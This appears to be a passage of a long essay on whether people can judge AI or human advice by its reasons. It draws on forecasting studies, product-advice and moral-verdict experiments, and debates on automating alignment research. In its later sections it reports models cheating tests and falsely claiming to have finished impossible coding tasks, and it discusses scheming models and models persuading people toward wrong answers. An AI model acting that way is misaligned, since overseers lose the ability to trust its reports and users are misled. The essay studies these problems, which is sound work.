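The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who, on 20 December 2013, saw a 2% chance that six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster reasoned that time was running out, that the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and that Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to do so. The talks did not resume, so the forecast scored (0.02 − 0)², or 0.0004. If they had resumed, it would have scored (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96.

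A forecaster who believes the chance is q but says p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The second part comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The event fails to happen 30% of the time, and then the worse forecast gets the better score, 0.25 compared with 0.49.

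### Sixty marks of good and bad reasoning

Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept each forecaster's first explanation for each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 explanations. Half of them had 35 words or fewer.

GPT-4o then scored every explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning, giving 0 if a pattern was absent, 1 if the evidence for it was partial and 2 if it was clear. The researchers expected most of the patterns to go with either good or bad forecasting. One good pattern is starting from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Bad patterns include relying on gut feeling and reducing a complicated situation to a single cause. A statistical procedure combined each explanation's scores into one, with weights based on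 how well each pattern predicted accuracy in other explanations.

Some questions are harder than others, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the crowd, meaning the median of the previous 11 forecasts. They subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive result means the forecaster did better. Of the forecasts, 43% beat the crowd and 48% did worse.

The combined reasoning score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.51 when the researchers averaged each person's results over a season, including only people with at least ten explained forecasts. For older text-analysis software, which mostly counts types of words, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

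### What such correlations mean for one piece of advice

For 5,190 of the explanations, at least three other forecasters rated how useful the reasons were. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the patterns that GPT-4o scored in the same explanations. The table uses these correlations to estimate the chance that, of two forecasts, the one with the better-rated reasons is also the more accurate. It also gives the likelihood ratio of an above-average rating, counting a forecast as right if its accuracy is above average. Both figures are approximate because they assume that ratings and accuracy follow bell curves.

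| Rating of the reasons | Correlation with accuracy | Better-rated forecast is more accurate | Likelihood ratio of an above-average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings, single forecasts | 0.07 | 52% | 1.1 |
| Reasoning patterns, all single forecasts | 0.19 | 56% | 1.3 |
| Reasoning patterns, forecasts that people also rated | 0.23 | 57% | 1.3 |
| People's ratings, averaged per forecaster | 0.40 | 63% | 1.7 |
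| Reasoning patterns, averaged per forecaster | 0.51 | 67% | 2.0 |

A correlation of 0.07 is barely better than a coin toss, and 0.19 is only a little better than that. If half of an adviser's forecasts are good, a reader who finds the reasons for one forecast better than average can be about 52% sure that the forecast is good. With the patterns, she could be 56% sure. The likelihood ratios behind these figures are about as small as those in the exam study.

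Luck partly explains the low correlation for single forecasts, because it affects every outcome but mostly cancels out over a season. In a separate comparison, a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the reasons are a poor guide to how good the forecast was when it was made. But someone who acts on one piece of advice gets a single outcome, which luck also affects. The higher figures in the last two rows apply only to a reader who has seen at least ten explanations from the same adviser.

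Bad reasons were more informative about a forecast's accuracy than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by reasoning score. The lowest group's accuracy score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's on average, roughly the difference between saying 41% and saying 20% about an event that doesn't happen. The third-lowest group was only 0.04 worse, and accuracy improved very little above that. Good reasoning was more informative than bad for the AI jury in competition mathematics, but forecasts depend a good deal on chance, even when the reasoning is excellent.

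### What human raters rewarded

The raters had an advantage over most people who ask a model for advice, because they had already made forecasts on the same questions. They also recognised many of the right things, giving higher ratings to explanations that relied on facts and considered how much time was left, and lower ratings to those that relied on gut feeling.

However, the raters gave far too much weight to length. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of the explanation (the square root of its word count), almost as high as with any reasoning pattern. Yet length was essentially unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts, with a correlation between -0.01 and 0.01 across the full set. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast once Karvetski and colleagues controlled for the other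 patterns.

Rewarding longer explanations has some basis when people write them. Forecasters who wrote more tended to be somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they were more diligent. Longer explanations from a language model also make users more confident, but their length is no evidence of diligence, because a model can write 500 words as easily as 50.

The comparison between 0.07 and 0.23 is not quite fair to the raters, because they saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the explanation fitted the forecast, which the raters couldn't judge without seeing the forecast. They were also applying a checklist of good forecasting habits rather than estimating how accurate each forecast would be. A user who sees both a model's advice and its reasons might do better than the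 raters.

People did better in a second dataset, which had 42,809 explanations for forecasts about 24 questions settled in summer 2025. Participants rated how much each explanation helped them revise their own forecasts. These ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly higher than the 0.16 for the reasoning patterns. When averaged per forecaster, the patterns again had the higher correlation, at 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings. It is unclear why people improved so much on single forecasts, since the questions, participants and instructions all differed between the datasets. Length was still the best predictor of people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.53.

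The second dataset also helps to rule out a problem with the first. GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events, and this could have influenced how it scored the explanations. Its scores predicted accuracy almost as well in the second dataset, where the outcomes are from 2025, too late to be in the training data.

### When a model writes the reasons

People wrote all of these explanations. A person who looks up a base rate or describes what would change their mind has usually made some effort, and careful people tend to forecast better. But a model can supply the same features for any conclusion. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) instructs each model forecaster to consider the time left, describe one scenario for "yes" and one for "no", and give extra weight to the status quo. Each explanation must also state why the forecast is not higher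 or lower and what would change it. If every explanation has these features, a reader cannot use them to tell good forecasts from bad ones. For a similar reason, Karvetski and colleagues dropped any pattern that had the same score in 99% of explanations.

Telling a model to reason well doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave four models 100 questions, first with a plain request for a probability and then with 37 variations of the prompt. Telling the models to start from a base rate improved the average Brier score by 0.011, and telling them to list pros and cons improved it by 0.009, but neither change was statistically significant. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030 and moved their forecasts further from 50%. A reader with a checklist would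 probably have preferred the explanations that mentioned base rates, although those forecasts were hardly more accurate. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may use some of these methods without being told to.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning behind models' right and wrong forecasts more directly. Six models answered questions about past events using only articles published before a chosen date. Another AI system that knew the outcome then identified the events that had led to it and the relevant articles. In some versions of the task, the six models also had to draw a diagram of the causes they expected to matter.

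| Version of the task | Measure | Right forecasts | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram, no search | Key events identified | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no diagram | Cited sources that were relevant | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and diagram | Key events identified | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and diagram | Cited sources that were relevant | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Only the last row shows a large difference, and for one of the six models, wrong forecasts sometimes cited more relevant sources than right ones. Drawing the diagram also didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Models that searched were right 68.8% of the time without the diagram and 64.4% with it. The measures are rough, because matching an event required similar wording and a date within a week, and human checkers accepted only 68% of the key events they reviewed. But the scoring used hindsight, and a reader deciding whether to trust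 a forecast doesn't have that, so she would probably find it even harder to tell right forecasts from wrong ones.

There is less evidence on how model-written reasons affect people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One version had instructions to forecast well, and another had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both made people 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker assistant gave no numerical predictions. Without one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. People therefore benefited even from an assistant instructed to reason badly. No group saw the predictions without discussion, so the reasons may have contributed little to the gain.

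A model trying to mislead people can make their answers less accurate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz, partly about future events, in which a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Models arguing for right answers raised people's accuracy more than paid human persuaders did, and models arguing for wrong answers lowered it more. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written reasons for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, even on everyday questions where they hardly need an expert.

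In forecasting, developers can reward a model for accuracy instead of a reader's approval. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models learned from rewards based on the Brier score and four similar measures, which compare forecasts with what happened. This training rewards accurate probabilities, but it doesn't directly reward explanations that help a reader judge those probabilities.

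### Judging a forecaster by results

People who build AI forecasters can read everything their systems write but still find it hard to tell from the text how well a system works. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. Most reviewed their bots' reasoning, and one called the process "vibes-based". Another had found a bug that sometimes garbled the instructions to the models. The models still produced forecasts, which were probably much worse but showed no obvious sign of the fault. A third builder tested changes by comparing the bot's forecasts on old questions with the outcomes. He needed at least 30 to 50 questions, and sometimes more than 100, to see whether a change had helped.

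A track record can be much stronger evidence than a single explanation. Suppose a user doesn't know whether an adviser is right 90% or 70% of the time, and then sees it get 18 of 20 questions right. That result is about ten times more likely if the adviser is right 90% of the time, since (0.9/0.7)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.3)² is roughly 10. The user has learned about the adviser's general accuracy, but still can't tell from the record which of its next answers will be wrong.

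Karvetski and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence for 990 forecasters over successive seasons:

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecaster's whole season |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning patterns | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Forecasters' results from the previous season were clearly the best guide to which of them would do well. For a single forecast, the patterns in its explanation were slightly more informative than those results, so reasons can add something to a track record. But this finding comes from a statistical model trained on thousands of human explanations with known outcomes, and a user reading one answer from an AI system doesn't have such a model.

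AI systems now have forecasting track records. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the gap at 0.26 points by summer 2026, which was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the choice of bot matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But those superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since.

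Such results have changed at least one expert's mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought the models were close, citing their tournament results, although he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

Track records can mislead too. A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training. In Chi and colleagues' tests without search, GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of all the questions, but on only 52.7% of those that began after its training data ended. A forecaster can also copy someone else's judgement. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than that price.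 None demonstrably beat it. Copying the price would have produced a better record than most entrants had, without any forecasting.

For long-range questions, there may be no relevant record. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included the failure of 50 years of work on vaccines and the difficulty of getting people to use preventive sprays against a mild illness. Alexander could not yet check the forecast against the outcome, so he asked another AI forecaster, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake.

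Alexander, who hopes the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI, also asked the two AI systems how likely that was. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He kept his hopes, deciding that the question was probably unlike those the systems had forecast well. AI forecasters' track records come mainly from questions that were settled within months, so those records do little to show whether he was right to discount the answers.

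## Advice with no answer key

Alexander's question about a treaty will eventually have an answer, and someone can then score the forecasts. The bakery owner will only see how one of her two choices turns out, so her question won't have an answer to score the advice against.

Missing feedback is one of several things that make advice qualitative. The lease decision involves many considerations, and there is no agreed rule for weighing them. Some depend on her values, such as how much she minds risking the first shop, and sensible people differ about that. The model also needs facts about her that she may not think to mention, such as whether she hopes to work less in a few years. The question of whether to have a second child has all of these features, but other questions have only some. Which film to watch depends almost entirely on taste, for example, but the viewer knows within two hours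 whether the advice was good.

### Good reasons for opposite choices

Suppose the bakery owner asks two models about the lease. The first recommends waiting, because the lease has no break clause, her winter takings are too low to cover two rents, and she would have to hire a manager. The second recommends signing, because shops on that corner rarely become available, rents nearby are rising, and her current shop sells out by noon on Saturdays. All six statements are true, and each set of three supports its conclusion.

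Which choice is better depends on quantities that neither reply mentions. Suppose a successful second shop would earn her £120,000 over five years, and a failed one would cost her £90,000. If p is the chance of success, signing has the better expected result when

p × 120,000 > (1 − p) × 90,000

which is true when p is above 43%. This treats losing a pound as exactly as bad as gaining one is good. If she would have to sell her home to cover the loss, she might count each pound lost as heavily as two pounds gained, and the threshold would rise to 60%. With a 50% chance of success, she should then sign on the first view of losses and wait on the second, although the six facts are the same. And if the chance were 40%, which evidence like this could hardly rule out, she should wait on either view.

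The worse recommendation may therefore contain no false statement or bad inference. Its mistake is to give some consideration the wrong weight or to leave one out. Reading the argument doesn't reveal either mistake, because the sentence "the winter risk outweighs the advantages of the location" looks the same whether or not it is true. If she would have accepted either reply, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if one choice is better for her.

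### Advice about what to buy

Shopping advice has a partial answer key. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) gives the example of a parent who needs a six-seat car for at most $20,000 and would prefer low running costs. Recommending a five-seat car is an error, but choosing one suitable minivan over another may be a reasonable trade-off. If someone asks for a "large and cheap" car, one adviser may favour the roomier option and another the cheaper one, and neither is necessarily wrong.

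The researchers first checked a factual part of the advice, whether the recommended car had the transmission or drivetrain the user asked for. They took 149 requests for car advice, posted on Reddit in 2019, that specified one of these features. Seven models answered each request three times, which gave 3,129 answers to compare with official vehicle records. The recommended car met the requirement in 356 cases and failed it in 34, half of them from one small model, Mistral-14B. Even on this factual question, the researchers could not classify the other 2,739 answers, about seven in eight, partly because it was unclear exactly which version of a car the model meant.

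For the rest of the advice, Hallak and colleagues compared the models' choices with products that people had named in reply to the same requests. Some of these replies were jokes, complaints or poor advice, so they are not an answer key, but the comparison helps to show whether a model overlooked a product or considered it and chose another. One model, Llama-70B, listed up to 40 plausible products for each request and then chose from its list.

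| | List included a product that people had named | Model chose such a product when its list included one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% |

With laptops, the model almost always listed a product that people had named, but more than half the time it chose one they hadn't. So most of the disagreement arose when it weighed the options. With headphones, much of the disagreement arose earlier, because the products people had named were missing from the model's list. A buyer who reads only the final recommendation and its reasons doesn't see the list or how the model weighed the options.

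Asking the model to think again might not help much. In another test, six models compared their own car recommendation with one from the replies, without being told where either came from or shown any explanation. A preference counted only if the model chose the same car in both orders. The models preferred the alternative in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases. This could mean that the first recommendation was usually better, but a model that gives too much weight to price will probably do so both times. Llama-8B had the lowest figure, and in a quarter of cases it chose whichever car came first. The test left out the models' explanations, so it cannot show whether reading them would help a buyer.

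### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

Advice about quarrels between people can't be checked against a known answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) decided who was at fault in each post and wrote a paragraph explaining why. The models then judged rewritten versions of the posts that kept the same underlying conflict. For a smaller set of posts, the researchers kept the original text and changed how they asked for the verdict.

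| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial details or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The story retold in the third person or a more neutral first person | 24.3% |
| The same instructions, moved to a separate message | 22.5% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

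The first figure is no more than chance variation, since three attempts at the same post gave differing results about 8% of the time. The other figures, except for the added remarks, are far above 8%.

In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for tea when caffeine often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. In its new explanation, Claude called him "paternalistic". His actions were the same in both versions, and a reader could find either verdict well argued.

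A changed verdict can be justified, since friends' opinions are some evidence about who was at fault, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change what it implies. But if each conflict has one right verdict, at least one of two different verdicts on it must be wrong, so a change in 24.3% of cases would mean that at least 12% of the verdicts, counting both versions, were wrong. The changes were most common in the closest cases, which are probably the ones where people most want advice. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54% of the time when the post was altered, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other person.

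The explanations gave little sign of any of this. They changed along with the verdicts, and the researchers call them "verdict-conditioned rationalizations", or post-hoc explanations. Third-person narration also made the wording of the explanations more confident, but only by about one word in 1,200, too little for a reader to notice.

Reasoning traces were slightly more informative. The four reasoning models tested still changed their verdicts 19.4% of the time when asked in a different way. For the three that showed their traces, the verdicts agreed across the different ways of asking only 38% of the time when every trace contained rechecking, compared with 76% when none did. The rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since both tend to occur when a case is close. Rechecking is therefore better evidence that the verdict could have gone the other way than that the model was careful.

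People who ask for advice rarely tell the model to assign blame, so the last row of the table is the closest to ordinary use. Without that instruction, the share of replies that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies offered support and practical suggestions instead. Another model sorted these replies into categories, a task that even people found hard to do consistently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who presented such conflicts from opposing perspectives and found that models endorsed both sides in nearly half of cases. Two people who had quarrelled could each consult a model and get good reasons for thinking they were right.

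### Judging the adviser instead of the argument

A reader who can't settle the question from the argument may try to judge the adviser. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The problem goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether an ordinary man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. It now arises whenever someone consults a chatbot on an unfamiliar subject. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that models often replace search and frequently give both personal and highly specialised advice.

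Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into two kinds. Exoteric statements are ones a novice may be able to check, such as that the lease has no break clause. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, such as that a second bakery usually takes three years to make a profit. The novice can't check these and is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman therefore thinks a novice can seldom get what he calls direct justification, which requires good grounds for believing the premises and for believing that they support the conclusion.

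A novice can get indirect justification from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages to reply, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even if she can't assess the answers. Goldman is more doubtful that speed and smoothness are signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it.

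These signs are even weaker when the adviser is a language model. It replies quickly and smoothly on every subject, and training on human approval rewards a convincing manner much as Brewer's paying clients do. Unanswered objections are a better sign, but it takes a capable opponent to raise them, which is why researchers test debate. When the bakery owner questions a single model, she is the opponent. She probably already assumes that it knows more about leases than she does, and its answering all her objections only confirms that.

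One of Goldman's four other sources of evidence is whether other experts agree. He points out that a guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Asking the same model again is a lot like consulting those followers. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text. In the study of moral verdicts, pairs of the four models agreed about 71% of the time on average, which could reflect shared training as well as good judgement.

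Another source is credentials, which Goldman treats as a form of agreement because the people who award them are vouching for the expert's methods and knowledge. A model's exam results are similar to credentials, but exams mostly test questions with settled answers. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model knows a lot about commercial leases, but much weaker evidence that it weighs their pros and cons well.

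A novice can also consider the expert's interests and biases. An estate agent who recommends signing stands to earn a commission, and the bakery owner can allow for that. A model's bias is harder to allow for because its direction varies. Training models to win approval can make them agree with users, but in the moral study, people who insisted they had done nothing wrong received slightly more blame.

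The last source is the expert's track record, which was the best guide to who would forecast well over a season. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes simulated communities, built from real people's probability judgements, whose members learned to give more weight to peers who outperformed them. They learned faster when they shared what they knew about each other's reputations. But this works only if members can see who did better. Nobody can compile a record of how often a model's advice on whether to open a shop was right, even though its predictions of shops' takings can be scored.

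Some philosophers doubt that such evidence is enough even with human experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that a novice would need real expertise to use Goldman's criteria as he intended. In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett distinguishes believing what an expert says from following an expert's recommendation, and argues that the second raises its own difficulties. One arises with the lease, where an adviser could be right about every fact, including the chance of success, and still give the bakery owner bad advice by assuming that she minds losses less than she does.

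### Research that nobody can test in time

The most detailed arguments about advice that nobody can check against a known answer concern alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many AI companies plan to have AI do much of this research. If the AI produces a convincing but mistaken argument that the next model is safe, the company may release a dangerous model.

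In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Most science lacks such a simple measure, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, neither exposes mistakes soon enough, so people can only think about the work and argue. His examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. Einstein's theory of relativity took deep conceptual thought but does not count, because others could test it. In alignment, conceptual research includes identifying new ways an AI system might become dangerous and judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

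Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, since disagreements in these fields are widespread and long-lasting. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (Clymer, 2025) gives an example from AI safety. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated how suddenly AI would become far more capable, and many people who followed the debate could not tell who was right. Clymer describes the worry that AI research will be like this, with reasonable points on every side and no way to know which are correct. Grading an argument may then be little easier than producing one. He adds that this could happen whenever an AI gives someone advice that conflicts with their opinions.

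Carlsmith also explains why an argument that would be good evidence from a person may be poor evidence from an AI. A detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that this suspect could invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence. The detective's second reason relies on evidence about the process that produced the story. People who review an AI's research may have little evidence of that kind, as the critics of Leike's proposal also pointed out.

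### When reviewers make the same mistakes

If reviewers' careless mistakes were random, a second reviewer would catch many that the first missed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, is concerned with mistakes that reviewers share. It discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people get it right even if they can't define a bus precisely. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future AI system is much harder to supervise.

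Human scientists make shared mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Experiments and a better theory later corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on the same kind of correction, because they may discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

An AI's mistakes will probably be harder to find than a person's. Training an AI on reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, in a test of whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. An AI can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of its arguments may be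 too unfamiliar for anyone to follow.

Most of the known mistakes models make are on tasks with a definite test. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can measure these rates because they know the tasks are impossible, but they have no similar way to measure how often a model overstates the case for a judgement about safety.

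Even if every piece of research is correct, people can make mistakes when combining them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all fail together.

As a made-up example, suppose a paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. Each reassuring paper then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten papers are independent, their combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that the model is scheming falls from 50% to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The combined ratio is then only 9.9, and the chance that the model is scheming is 9% instead of 0.1%. Adding more papers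 based on the same theory could never raise the ratio above 10.

The same is true of the reasons in a single reply. If a model gives the bakery owner five reasons to wait, and all of them depend on next winter's takings being as low as last winter's, the number of reasons should not reassure her much. She may not notice the shared assumption, because each reason can be sensible by itself.

### Whether people can get better at judging

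The optimistic case starts from Leike's idea that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Carlsmith points out that anyone who expects human researchers to solve the alignment problem already assumes that people can recognise someone else's solution. He adds that evaluation only needs to be good enough to get work from AI that matches the best human experts. Philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the answer, but someone who has to act on a conclusion needs more than agreement that the argument for it is good, as the two replies about the lease show.

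Clymer proposes to reward models for how they investigate a question, so that graders don't need to know the answer. Graders would judge whether a model changed its view appropriately in response to evidence and whether it identified the important uncertainties. They would work on questions where they had no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like gun control. Developers would then test the models on events and discoveries from after their training data ended. Several models trained in slightly different ways could debate an important decision and give a joint answer. He argues that the advice only needs to be better than the conclusions people would have reached without it.

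This method avoids rewarding a model simply for agreeing with the grader, but it still rewards reasoning that looks good, and how good the reasoning looked was only a weak guide to the accuracy of single forecasts. Clymer accepts that a model trained this way might learn to make its reasoning look reasonable to people, and says the method works only if the model is already making an honest effort. In the comments on his essay, one critic objected that the worrying mistakes are the ones that are hard to tell from good work. The critic found that correcting a language model's mathematics often took longer than doing the work alone. Clymer replied that a model trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can recognise such mistakes in training.

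AI critics could also help, as they helped some of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. But if a critic finds nothing missing, people can't easily check whether it is right. Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems for methods that break a large question into smaller ones, including some forms of debate. Some of the smaller questions still call for judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to a more advanced one. These methods also have no good way to combine the answers when the uncertainties are related, as they are in the ten papers. Breaking up the question is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

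Carlsmith's main hope is to do the testable work first. AI systems that are good at experiments could run many of them on the methods people use to evaluate arguments. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps readers find the ones they had missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with questions that only specialists can answer.

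Such experiments could show which methods deserve more trust, but they all need questions where someone knows the answer or knows where the mistake is. We have to judge whether a method that works on those questions will also work on questions without a known answer, because nobody can check this directly. Carlsmith suggests studying how models behave as questions get harder, and extrapolating. That is reasonable if the harder questions are of the same kind, but deciding how much a loss should count is a different kind of question from predicting which shops will make money.
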